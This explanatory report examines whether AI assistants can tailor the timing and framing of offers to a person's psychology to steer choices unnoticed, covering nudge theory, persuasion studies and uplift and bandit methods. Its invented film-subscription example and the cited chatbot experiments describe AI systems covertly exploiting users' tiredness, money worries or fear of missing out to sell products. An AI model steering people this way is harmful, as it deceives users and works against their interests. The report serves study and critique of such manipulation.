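# Can AI fit the timing and framing of offers to a person's psychology well enough to steer choices unnoticed?

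## What it means to fit an offer to a person

Fitting an offer to a person means using information about that person to decide what to offer, when to offer it and how to word it. Salespeople have long done this by observing their customers. Software can do it for millions of people at once, using records of what each person has bought, typed, ignored or walked past. Behavioural economists, health psychologists, marketers, lawyers and computer scientists have all studied parts of this, often under different names.

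In an invented example, a phone assistant has access to a user's calendar, messages, sleep data and bank alerts. One Thursday, these suggest that she slept five hours last night, that her account will be nearly empty until payday, and that she worries about being left out of things her friends do. The company behind the assistant also sells a film subscription at £9.99 a month. At 9:40 that night, the assistant tells her that three of her friends joined this week and that the subscription costs only 33p a day. It could instead have waited until Saturday morning and given her the monthly price and a short description.

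Every word of that message could be true. The price is the same at either hour, and the button for declining is just as large. But the software has picked a moment when she is tired, a unit of price that looks small to someone short of money, and a reason that may work on someone who hates missing out. Whether these choices make her more likely to subscribe has to be tested rather than assumed.

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge published a very similar example in 2024. In it, an assistant recalls a user's remark about feeling overworked and uses it as an opening to sell a cinema ticket. They expect companies to bid for such openings in a market they call the "intention economy". At the time they described this market as an aspiration of the technology industry, and their evidence was research papers and corporate announcements, such as Apple's 2024 tools for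 predicting which app action a user may want next. They were forecasting where the money would go and did not measure whether the assistant's cinema suggestion sells tickets.

### What, when and in what words

*Personalized nudging* (Mills, 2020) distinguishes choosing which option to push a person towards from choosing how to push them. A shop that recommends running shoes to runners is doing the first. The second covers the moment and the wording of the offer, which are the only parts this report considers.

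It makes sense to set the choice of product aside, because people want different things and a film subscription will naturally sell better to people who like films. If the product and the price stay fixed and only the hour and the words change, any difference in what people choose comes from the presentation. Fitting the presentation to a person also takes a different kind of knowledge. Knowing that someone gives in late at night, or that she follows her friends, might help to sell her almost anything, while knowing her taste in films helps to sell her films.

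In practice these jobs overlap. In 2019 the ethicist Daniel Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, described a fitness app, Garmin Connect, that responded when a user took fewer steps than usual by showing a graph of the drop next to a list of healthy work habits. One item on the list was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, presented as ordinary advice. The drop in steps triggered the advertisement and also made a health product the natural thing to sell. If sales rose, it would be hard to tell whether the timing or the choice of product was responsible.

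### The vocabulary

*Choice architecture* is the way options are presented to a person: their order, defaults, wording and timing. *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the example of the shelves beside a supermarket checkout. Someone has to choose whether to put chocolate or fruit there, and either choice affects what people buy. Online, a designer can also test several versions on real customers and keep the one that sells best.

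A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour predictably without removing options or much changing incentives. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) reviews research in which it raised participation among new employees in the United States from 49% to 86%. The full definition, quoted by Mills (2022) in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, adds that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. A large discount is not a nudge, because it changes incentives. A subscription that takes one tap to start but a call to a premium-rate number to end is not a nudge either, because leaving it is neither easy nor cheap. The CMA classes that phone call as "sludge", meaning friction that, without good reason, stops people from doing what they want.

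*Framing* means describing the same option in different words. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites a classic medical example: patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when told its survival rate than its mortality rate, though both rates give the same information. Similarly, 33p a day, £9.99 a month and £119.88 a year are about the same price, but a late-night message would probably quote the daily figure.

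*Receptivity* is a person's willingness and ability, at a given moment, to take in and act on a message. The term comes from health programmes that use phone data to decide when to send support. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* distinguishes receptivity from vulnerability, a state in which something bad is likely to happen to the person's health, and from opportunity, a state in which a good change is likely. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a trial with older adults, a chatbot checked receptivity directly by asking people whether they felt able and willing to do an activity later that day. It suggested a half-hour walk only if they said yes.

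The film company will not ask, and it has less reason to distinguish vulnerability from receptivity. A health programme looks for moments when someone needs help and can use it, whereas a seller mostly wants them to accept the offer. Tiredness that a doctor would consider a vulnerability may look like receptivity in sales data.

*Risk response* is how strongly a person reacts to possible losses, gains and uncertainty. One traveller pays extra for a refundable ticket that another considers a waste of money. A related trait is regret aversion, the fear that a decision will look wrong in hindsight, which the CMA lists as one reason shoppers may overreact to time-limited offers. If people differ in these traits, a system could in principle emphasise possible gains to one person and possible losses to another.

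*Tailoring* means choosing the content, framing or timing of a message based on information about the individual who gets it. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* gives the example of a programme where only users who have said they don't eat fruit are told why it matters. Putting someone's name at the top of an email is much more superficial, since it signals that the message is relevant without making it so. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) reviewed the health research on tailoring and found results that were "generally positive but not consistently so".

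### From the cafeteria to the algorithm

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the nudge famous in their 2008 book of that name. They drew on decades of experiments in which people relied on mental shortcuts instead of weighing every option. They reasoned that if a cafeteria's layout affects what people eat anyway, the manager may as well put the fruit in front of the cake.

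That cafeteria has one layout for everybody, and a layout that helps most customers may do nothing for some and harm a few. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. This is close to impossible with trays and counters, but websites and apps do it all the time. Susser calls the result an "adaptive choice architecture".

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, had already given the moving version a name. She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one. But the hump is the same for every vehicle, ambulances included, and it does nothing further once a car has passed. Google Maps registers the missed turn and works out a new route from the car's position and the traffic ahead. For Yeung a hypernudge involves updating in three directions:

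- The system changes the person's choices in response to what that person does and to changes in the surroundings.
- Data flow back to whoever runs the system, who can store them and use them for something else.
- The system also adjusts the person's choices in the light of trends across the whole population of users.

Yeung calls such nudges "extremely powerful and potent", and many later writers have taken up the idea. But her article is a legal and political argument and reports no experiment measuring how strong these nudges are. Drivers who follow Google Maps usually want to reach their destination, so the example shows how the updating works but gives little evidence about whether it can steer people toward choices they didn't want to make.

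In a 2022 article, Mills later defined a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, so tailoring alone is not enough. He discusses a programme that texted American high-school students about their applications for financial aid. It told students who had not begun to start, told those who were halfway to finish, and reminded those who had finished about extra documents. The messages fitted the individual, but they required only a short script and the existing text-message system, and their content changed only at set intervals, so Mills does not count the programme as hypernudging.

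He adds persistence to Yeung's account. Each refusal of a hypernudge prompts another attempt, perhaps in another form, whereas a speed hump, he points out, does not chase the driver down the road. Each attempt may be easy to dismiss, but the effort of dismissing them adds up, and sometimes the only way out is to stop using the service. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid.

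The film subscription offer starts as an ordinary tailored nudge. It becomes a hypernudge if the user swipes the message away and the assistant tries different wording on Sunday, records that she opened the new message, and uses that result to write the next week's message.

A third term, the *autonomous choice architect*, dates from 2022 and describes who or what selects the way choices are presented. It treats this as a problem of picking, from a set of possible designs, the one that will probably serve an objective best. An algorithm can do that separately for each user, and faster than any marketing department. People still decide which designs and data the algorithm may use, and whether it should maximise subscriptions sold this month or subscriptions that customers are still glad of in a year. A message at twenty to ten on a Thursday may well be the best choice for the first objective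 but may not be for the second.

With language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the wording of an offer no longer has to come from a list that someone wrote in advance. The agent in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) wrote weekly messages to help people save electricity and hot water. Each round, it received a summary of a participant's background, psychological measures, recent consumption, earlier suggestions and any comments on them. It matched this summary against a library of conservation advice and rewrote the chosen items as plain instructions for that person. This comes close to a full hypernudge, though for a benign purpose. But because the messages were weekly, the agent tailored their content and wording and had little to do with choosing when to send them.

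Engineers have begun to draw up general designs for such systems. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) collects 68 nudging strategies from the literature and combines them with user profiling in a single software architecture. Ethical and legal checks are part of the architecture, rather than left to whoever writes the code. Someone building the film company's assistant could probably find most of the parts in the published literature, but still wouldn't know from them how well the assistant would work.

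### Four questions in one

Whether AI can steer people unnoticed by fitting the timing and framing of offers to their psychology is four separate questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others.

To fit an offer to a person, a system has to infer that person's state from data that may be incomplete. A watch may record only five hours of sleep because the person took it off for the rest of the night, and an empty bank account may be one of two. Mood and attitude to risk are harder to infer than how long someone slept or how much money they have.

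A fair test of whether fitting an offer to a person changes what they choose compares the fitted offer with a good generic one, because almost any offer will sell more than making no offer. If framing a price as "33p a day" works equally well on everyone, the company gained nothing by studying the individual user.

The person certainly notices the message and probably guesses that the company wants her money. Mills thinks most people assume this about a firm like Google but struggle to see how a particular search or "like" affects what the firm shows them next. It is harder for her to notice that the offer was fitted to her, because she sees only the Thursday version and can't compare it with the Saturday one. Susser adds that people stop paying attention to tools they use every day and focus on what they are trying to get done.

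Fitting an offer to a person isn't necessarily wrong. The same methods could get a tired person to go to bed, or a worried one to open a savings account. Even a single feature can both help and harm people. The CMA notes that one-click buying saves shoppers time but also leads them to make purchases they didn't want.

No study seems to have tested timing, framing, a model of the person and concealment together, so any overall answer has to come from combining research on the separate parts.

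It helps to distinguish three words here. *Persuasion*, in its simplest form, gives someone reasons and leaves her to judge them. *Steering* is broader and covers anything that directs a choice, including a default setting that offers no reasons. *Manipulation* is normally an accusation. Susser defines it as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making, which makes the third of the four questions decisive. Yeung distinguishes two complaints that critics make about nudges: that the people behind them may have illegitimate motives, and that many nudges work by bypassing a person's reasoning, which would count against them even when the motive is good. A charity that sent the Thursday-night message with good motives would avoid the first complaint but still face the second.

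## Three answers to the question

Researchers tend to give one of three answers. Some hold the covert-steering view, that AI can already redirect choices without people noticing and that tailoring will strengthen this effect. Others hold the small-gains view, that tailoring messages to individuals adds little to a good general message and that getting anyone to pay attention is the harder problem. A third group holds the tailored-help view, that tailoring choices to people mostly helps them and that whether it is wrong depends on the aims and safeguards.

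A reader can agree with parts of all three answers. They might think that a trusted chatbot steers shoppers very well, that information about the individual shopper makes it almost no more effective, and that a chatbot built for better aims would help the same shoppers.

### The covert-steering view

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Digital systems record far more about a person than any salesperson could observe, including her weak moments.
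2. They can test endless variations on millions of people and keep whatever works.
3. They reach her through tools that she trusts and has stopped noticing.
4. People mostly resist an influence only when they recognise it.
5. So AI can steer people's choices without their noticing, and will do it better as it learns more about each of them.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that digital systems collect more information about people. People reveal their weaknesses by working, commuting and sending messages, so staying off social media would not help much. The data may also reveal things a person does not know about herself, because software can compare her with people who behave similarly. The user in the film-subscription example may never have realised that she spends more when she sleeps badly.

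Knowing about a person's weak moment is useful only to someone who can reach them during it. A shop has to wait for customers to walk in, but an advertiser with access to a phone can send a notification whenever a sale looks likely. Susser and colleagues discuss Uber, which urged drivers to stay on the road with messages such as one telling them they were $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary and the pressure fairly obvious. They then imagine a version, very close to the Thursday-night offer, in which the app ties the target to the driver's unpaid bills and hides how it works.

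Endless testing matters because persuasion is hard to get right by hand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on how AI could damage collective reasoning, compares difficult persuasion strategies to a complex engine design. They may work well, but only after someone finds the exact version that suits a particular target. Human persuaders never have enough data or time to do that, whereas an AI system could draw on millions of conversations with similar people. The essay presents this as a guess, and it assumes the system can tell what worked. That is easy when the goal is to sell a subscription, but much harder when it is a change of mind that shows up months later.

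Trust is the newest part of the argument. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out that an ordinary online advert is separate from the content around it, so people can scroll past it, block it or learn to recognise it. In a conversation, the model that answers the question also chooses and describes the products, so there is no separate advert to block. Outsiders would also struggle to check for bias because they can't see the model's instructions or logs.

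The same trust gives the system more information about its users. Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), says that people often write to a chatbot as if to a confidant, and that it could prompt them to reveal more. He calls the result "the industrialization of influence", but adds that a fully personalised version of the internet is not here yet.

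Yeung isn't persuaded by the argument that users agreed to all this when they accepted the terms of service. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Even someone who read them all wouldn't learn every way their data might be used, because companies collect data partly in the hope of finding uses they haven't thought of yet. She also thinks that agreeing to let a company process your data is different from agreeing to let it deceive you.

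People who hold this view can now cite an experiment as well as arguments. Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots told to promote certain books steered many shoppers towards them, mostly without the shoppers noticing. But they did not compare a pitch fitted to the shopper with a generic one, so the result supports the claim about trusted tools much better than the claim about tailoring. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a real advertiser, who would match products to people instead of promoting books at random, might do better still. That is plausible, but much of the improvement would come from choosing a better product for each person, not from better timing or wording.

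The argument is probably weakest where it assumes that having more data about a person reveals what will influence their choices. A company might have ten years of someone's location data and still not know whether "33p a day" will appeal to her more than "£9.99 a month".

### The small-gains view

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, put the sceptical case at greatest length. They wrote about elections, but most of their reasons apply equally to selling things:

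1. A message does nothing until it gets someone's attention, and AI makes messages cheaper without making attention any less scarce.
2. What makes a message persuasive is mostly the same for everyone.
3. The differences that remain are hard to read from the data that companies and campaigns hold.
4. People are harder to move in ordinary life than in experiments.
5. So fitting a message to an individual adds little to a good general message, and adds even less outside the laboratory.

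A language model can write a million personal messages for very little money, but reaching a million people still costs about what it did before, and each message competes with everything else on the phone. Felix Simon, one of the two, returned to this point a year later in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that the latest models are very persuasive in experiments, but calls that the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view she already holds is harder still.

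Some of the best support for the idea that persuasion works much the same way on everyone comes from researchers whose other findings sound alarming. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted AI systems against professional canvassers and champion debaters, and the AI systems won. The researchers traced the advantage to the amount of information the systems could produce quickly, which doesn't require knowing anything about the reader. Two members of the team, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, had earlier compared messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals with messages it didn't tailor, and found no reliable difference, a result cited by Simon and Altay. Someone can therefore worry about persuasive AI while doubting that personal data adds much to its influence.

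Others read the research differently. According to Kellogg Insight, the common theme in studies of personalised AI messages, if there is one, is that tailored messages beat generic ones. Simon and Altay attribute part of the disagreement to how studies measure persuasion. Studies that ask people how persuasive they find a message tend to report much larger effects than studies that check whether attitudes changed.

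Simon and Altay also argue that records are patchy and go out of date, and that what someone buys is weak evidence of how she thinks. A company that knew a customer's habits in March may not know that she lost her job in April. They doubt that data from chatbot conversations will be free of these faults, and they expect AI companies to keep it from outsiders. That would hinder a political party, but not a company that sells through its own assistant.

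Even a campaign with good data may not use it. Simon and Altay describe strategists who override a model's recommendation on gut feeling or settle for the first approach that seems good enough. People may also notice heavy tailoring and dislike it. Teeny, who is more impressed by personalisation than Simon and Altay are, agrees that it can backfire if it feels creepy.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026) calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered to pay attention to a long conversation, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and trust the system by default. He thinks this helps explain why he could find no sign of AI swaying voters in the 2026 American midterms.

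Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, takes a middle position. Linch's best guess is that AI persuades better than the median person but not as well as the median professional. Linch bases this guess more on the weak signs outside the lab than on the experiments, but also thinks that experiments can understate AI's persuasiveness. Researchers work under practical and ethical limits, so they may never see what a model can do for someone willing to let it lie.

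If the small-gains view is right, the widespread belief in covert steering needs an explanation. Simon and Altay point to a well-documented tendency for people to think others are more gullible than themselves. This might explain why fears of mass manipulation spread so easily, but it can't show that the fears are mistaken.

Much of the case concerns persuaders who must first get a person's attention. The film company's assistant already has the user's attention before it mentions films, because she opens it herself, perhaps to check her calendar. Tadepalli expressly sets aside cases in which an AI system controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. Scarce attention is therefore a good reason to doubt the influence of political chatbots, but a rather poor reason to doubt the influence of an assistant already on someone's phone.

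The claim that personal data adds little could still be true of the assistant. One extra buyer in every hundred would be far from mind control, but it would mean 100,000 more sales for a shop that sends the offer to ten million people.

### The tailored-help view

Critics and sceptics mostly discuss tailoring as a threat and disagree about its size. The designers of health programmes that decide when to send support see it as a service. Their reasoning fits into the same form:

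1. Something has to decide how options appear, and no arrangement is neutral.
2. People differ, so an arrangement that suits one person will fail another.
3. Information about a person can show what she needs and when she can use it, as well as where she is weak.
4. An influence that serves a person's own goals, and that she can see and refuse, does not wrong her.
5. So fitting choices to people can serve them better than treating everyone alike, and whether it is wrong depends on aims and safeguards.

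Facebook, for example, has to choose which posts to show each user first. Yeung reports that in the mid-2010s the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300. Facebook could rank them by date, by popularity or by what the user seemed to enjoy, but it had to put them in some order. Even ranking by date would favour the friends who post most often.

Yeung criticizes hypernudges, but she also provides one of the better arguments for them. Guidance that adapts to each driver avoids the bluntness of the speed hump in her example. A pension default can be just as blunt, since a contribution that suits a well-paid fifty-year-old may be a mistake for someone with high-interest debts.

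An assistant could use the same data to help the tired user with an almost empty bank account, by holding back every sales message until morning or warning her that a new subscription would leave her overdrawn. Salvi and colleagues think that a shopping chatbot could in principle help people work out what they want, flag misleading claims and put their needs ahead of the retailer's margins. In politics, Simon and Altay think tailored information could help groups that the mainstream media often neglect, such as first-time voters and speakers of minority languages. They think the important question for democracy is whether citizens still come across a range of views.

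Defenders who argue that tailoring doesn't wrong people can find some support in Susser and colleagues, even though they are critics of hidden influence. They say that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are transparent and correct people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them. But those nudges treat everyone the same way, and Susser and colleagues worry more about hidden influence the more closely it is targeted. To answer them, a defender of tailoring has to show that the targeting is open, as it was when the chatbot for older adults asked whether they felt up to an activity before suggesting a walk.

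Telling people about a nudge may make it less effective. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthy food is at the front because customers are then more likely to choose it. The sign deals with the complaint about hidden influence, especially if people can eat elsewhere, but she expects it to weaken the nudge. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such mechanisms "work best in the dark". If he is right, a well-meaning designer will sometimes have to choose between effectiveness and honesty.

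The premises also support only the claim that fitting choices to people *can* serve them, not that it mostly does. Whether it does depends a great deal on who is paying. Salvi and colleagues note that language models are expensive to run and that advertising is a tempting way to cover the cost. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues quote, thinks the warning sign is that the persuader's interests diverge from those of the person being persuaded. A public health service and a film company could therefore run the same software and deserve very different amounts of trust.

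The sceptics' arguments also apply to AI meant to help people. Simon expects the same bottlenecks to limit persuasive AI "for good and ill", and if knowing a person adds little when selling her a subscription, it may add little when helping her to stop smoking. But helpers have the advantage of cooperation, which sellers seldom get. Someone who wants to stop smoking can tell the programme when her cravings come and ask it to interrupt her, so it doesn't have to compete for her attention or guess her state of mind.

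### Where the views disagree

The table shows what each view implies about the points that evidence or argument might settle. Some entries, particularly those about timing, follow from a view's premises rather than from anything its holders wrote.

| | Covert-steering view | Small-gains view | Tailored-help view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Systems can detect weak moments, and an offer at such a moment is much more likely to succeed. | The data rarely reveal the right moment, and good timing cannot rescue a message that nobody reads. | Systems can find moments when someone needs help and can use it, especially if they ask. |
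| Framing | Wording fitted to a person's weaknesses beats the best general wording. | The best general wording does nearly as well for almost everyone. | Fitted wording helps more people understand their options than a single version would. |
| Persuasion by language models | It is already strong, and personal data will make it stronger. | It may be strong, but its strength comes from facts and skill that work on everyone. | It can help people to reach goals that they already have. |
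| Detection | Most people will not notice the steering, and labels will not help much. | People ignore most messages, and often notice and dislike heavy tailoring. | People can know about the tailoring and still benefit from it. |
| Carry-over to the market | Effects grow as assistants gain trust, data and practice. | Effects shrink once people are busy, distracted or suspicious. | Benefits carry over where the provider does well by serving the user. |
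| Wrongness | Hidden steering damages a person's autonomy even when the result is good for her. | The harm is smaller than critics fear, and alarm about it distracts from bigger problems. | It depends on whose goals the tailoring serves, and on whether the person can see it and refuse. |

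## How a system learns when and how to make an offer

Software that learns how to make offers works in a loop. For the film company's assistant, one round might go like this:

1. The assistant collects signals, such as the user's sleep data, her bank alerts and what she has just typed.
2. From these it estimates her state, perhaps "probably tired and probably short of money".
3. It either waits or sends one of several versions of the offer.
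4. It records whether she subscribes, swipes the message away or does nothing.
5. It updates its estimates of what works on people in that state, and starts again.

The system can learn about timing because it has the option to wait. If the assistant runs the loop every hour and usually waits, it is choosing when to make an offer, even though nobody gave it a timetable.

### From signals to a state

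AFM's *Hyperpersonalisation* (2025), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator, lists the signals a company might use, including clicks, searches, viewing time, when someone uses an app, location, device type and conversations with chatbots. Wearables add data on sleep, heart rate and movement. A system can also ask people how they feel, which is often simpler.

The system then turns these records into a description of the person. The AFM cites research that estimates extraversion, materialism and attitude to risk from phone use, bank transactions and chatbot conversations. Software can also infer moods to some extent. But the AFM stresses that the estimates are far from perfect.

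The records also have gaps. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* that filling a gap with data from similar days can mislead, because the gaps may not be random. If the user takes off her watch during the weeks when she sleeps worst, an assistant that fills in her usual nights will wrongly treat her as well rested.

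### Who will buy and who can be moved

A seller might seem to need only a prediction of who is likely to buy. What it should want to know is how much difference the offer makes. This is the *uplift*:

uplift = P(buy | offer, person, moment) − P(buy | no offer, same person and moment)

Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Both probabilities should cover the same period, say the next seven days. Otherwise the seller will count a sale as new when the offer only brought it forward from Friday to Thursday.

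*Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) criticizes ordinary marketing models for selecting the customers most likely to buy after a campaign instead of those who will buy because of it. Suppose a film fan has a 40% chance of subscribing this week without an offer and a 42% chance with one, while another user has a 3% chance without it and an 11% chance with it. A system that looks for likely buyers will pick the fan. But sending the offer to 100 people like the fan adds about two sales, compared with about eight for 100 people like the other user.

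*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes the four types of customer that marketers usually distinguish:

- *Sure things* buy with or without the offer.
- *Lost causes* don't buy either way.
- *Persuadables* buy only if they get the offer.
- *Do-not-disturbs* would have bought, but the offer puts them off.

A person can be a different type at different times. The film company's user might be a persuadable on Thursday night and a lost cause on Saturday morning. Good timing largely means finding the moments when she is persuadable, which may not be the moments when she is most likely to buy. If she browses films every Friday at nine, an offer made then will seem to work very well, although she may have been about to subscribe anyway. Švihrová and colleagues likewise point out that telling someone to go for a walk at the time they usually walk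 does nothing to build a new habit.

Uplift can be the same for a user who will love the service and one who is too tired to refuse it, so it doesn't show why someone is persuadable.

Nobody can observe uplift for one person at one moment, because that person either gets the offer or doesn't. A company can estimate it by making offers at random and comparing similar people who did and didn't get one. *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing* (2018) describes the simplest method, which is to build one model of the people who got the offer and another of those who didn't, then subtract the second model's prediction for a person from the first's.

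Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York, some of whom got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then compared ways of choosing whom to remind if the university could reach only half the students. Reminding a random half would produce half the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminding the half with the highest estimated uplift would produce about 68% of it, and the best method they tried, which combined uplift with ordinary prediction, would produce about 75%.

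Reminding the students most likely to apply worked fairly well, while reminding those least likely to apply, who might seem to need it most, worked very poorly. Ordinary prediction can therefore be useful, but without an experiment the university would not have known which group to remind first. The study concerns whom to remind, but a system that chooses when to send an offer faces the same problem in choosing moments.

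### How a bandit algorithm learns

A *bandit algorithm* is a learning method that tries several actions, observes the results and shifts towards the actions that work best. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them has to decide whether to keep playing the best one so far or try another. A *contextual* bandit also takes the situation into account, in this case the user's estimated state.

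*Thompson sampling* is a common way to strike the balance. Suppose that, among users who are tired and short of money, the film company has quoted the daily price 40 times and made six sales. It has quoted the monthly price only four times and sold nothing. For each wording, the system keeps a spread of plausible success rates, which is wide when it has few results and narrows as more come in. It then takes three steps:

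1. It draws one rate at random from each spread.
2. It sends the wording with the higher draw.
3. It adds the result to that wording's record, which changes the spread for next time.

If the system starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, its average estimate for a wording is (sales + 1) ÷ (offers + 2). This gives 7/42 for the daily price and 1/6 for the monthly price, which are equal, at about 17%. But four results are much weaker evidence than 40, so the spread for the monthly price is much wider. The monthly price will win the draw about 42% of the time, even though it has led to no sales. One sale would raise its estimate to 29%, while one more sale at the daily price would raise that estimate only to 19%. As results accumulate, the system makes fewer and fewer offers with wordings that don't work.

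Švihrová and colleagues recommend that health programmes keep "no intervention" as one of the actions. A seller can do this too, but the system has to count sales that happen without an offer. If it scores every action by whether the user subscribes within a week, sending an offer scores higher on average than waiting only when the offer makes a subscription more likely. If it counts only clicks on its own messages, waiting always scores zero and the system will learn to send something every time.

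A system can't learn much about one user from her responses alone. Suppose that a gain framing would succeed with her 12% of the time and a loss framing 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two apart would take about 245 offers with each. At one offer a week, that is more than nine years, and she can subscribe only once. The system therefore has to learn mostly from people who resemble her, and if it estimates her state poorly, it will learn what works on people who don't.

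People also change, so Švihrová and colleagues suggest a sliding window, in which the system uses only recent results. A short window lets it adapt quickly when someone loses her job, but a couple of unusual evenings can skew its estimates. A longer window makes it more stable but slower to adapt. The researchers regard the right length as an open problem.

Many systems learn only some of the decisions involved in making an offer. MiWaves, an app to help young adults cut down on cannabis, learned how likely it should be to send a message after each check-in, but it picked the message at random from a list, as Ghosh, Hung and colleagues (2025) explain in *It felt more real*.

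### What a language model changes

If a bandit uses a language model to write a new message every time, it can't build up a record of successes and failures for any one message, because each is sent only once.

One solution is to track how well each type of message does. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025) had a bandit algorithm choose among gain framing, loss framing, comparison with other people and a prompt to track one's own progress. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a message of that type, using the participant's confidence, openness to social influence, focus on gains or losses, and a few sentences about their day. The participant rated the message, and the rating updated the algorithm.

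In that month-long trial, 54 people rated 941 messages. Those written by GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 3.8 out of 5, compared with about 2.7 for fixed templates, but they were also longer, which may have raised their ratings. Whether the bandit or the language model chose the type made no clear difference.

The formula that Song and colleagues used for the bandit helps explain this. A participant's state raised or lowered the scores of all four types by the same amount, so it could never change which type scored highest. The bandit could learn which type people liked best in general, but not which type suited which person. To learn that, it would need a formula in which a trait can raise the score of one framing and lower that of another. When the researchers later looked for such patterns in the ratings, they found little sign of them.

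Another solution is to train a second model to judge messages before anyone sees them. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A language model writes several notifications for the same video in different styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A smaller model then picks the one likely to get the most clicks. To train it, the platform showed pairs of notifications to small groups of users and recorded which got more clicks. In tests, the smaller model picked the right one about 74% of the time. Where the system replaced a notification, clicks rose by 14%. The system fits the wording to the video rather than the person, so this result shows that software can learn to write better notifications, but not that it can tailor them to individuals.

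In *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, a survey of such systems, Agrawal (2026) warns that companies often credit a message's wording with gains that come from better timing or a better choice of product. In one of the better-controlled comparisons, the delivery company DoorDash changed only the message and kept the user, item and time the same. Engagement rose by 1.8% compared with templates that already included personal details. Across the deployments Agrawal reviewed, the reported gains were much larger when the language model replaced a fixed template than when it replaced a good personalised one.

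Language models can also estimate a person's traits from what she writes. Someone who types "everyone at work has seen it except me" may be worried about being left out, which her purchase history might never show. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained small statistical models, known as probes, on a language model's internal activity as it processed persuasive conversations. The probes could estimate the personality of the person being persuaded and detect which rhetorical strategies the persuader used. Traits such as extraversion were correlated with which strategies worked in these past conversations, but a seller would still have to test whether switching strategy to match someone's personality makes her more likely to buy.

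A system also learns faster from conversation than from notifications, which get at most one response and often none. In a chat, the user may explain that the subscription is too expensive, and the assistant can try quoting the price per day in its next message.

### What tailoring is worth

Even with a perfect estimate of everyone's state, tailoring pays only if different people need different messages. Write p for the chance that a given person buys when she sees a given framing, and E for the average over everyone. Then:

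value of tailoring = E[max over framings of p] − max over framings of E[p]

The first term is the average result when each person gets the framing that works best on her. The second is the average result when everyone gets the one framing that works best on average. The difference is what a company could gain from knowing its customers perfectly.

Suppose the film company has two equally large groups of users. Prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, gives some reason to think that they might respond differently to the two framings:

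| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain framing | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Loss framing | 5% | 11% | 8% |
| Better framing for each group | 12% | 11% | 11.5% |

The best single message is the gain framing, which converts 9% of users. Perfect tailoring converts 11.5%, so its value is 2.5 percentage points.

But the company has to guess which group a user belongs to. If it guesses right 70% of the time in both groups, it converts 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 5% = 9.9% of group A and 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 6% = 9.5% of group B. The average is 9.7%, so the company gains only 0.7 of the 2.5 points.

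The company's conversion rate is 5.5% plus 6 percentage points times its accuracy. If its accuracy is below about 58%, tailoring converts fewer users than the single message, which converts 9%. A company that guessed by tossing a coin, for example, would convert 8.5%.

A system can avoid this harm by using the gain framing unless it estimates at least a 58% probability that a user belongs to group B. A bandit could learn this rule from its results, because the loss framing would fail among users it had wrongly placed in group B. The danger comes mainly from systems that act on uncertain predictions without checking the results.

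An experiment would need roughly 27,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 9.7% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the full 2.5 percentage points would take only about 2,300 per arm. A study with a few hundred participants that finds no benefit from tailoring therefore can't rule out a gain of 0.7 points.

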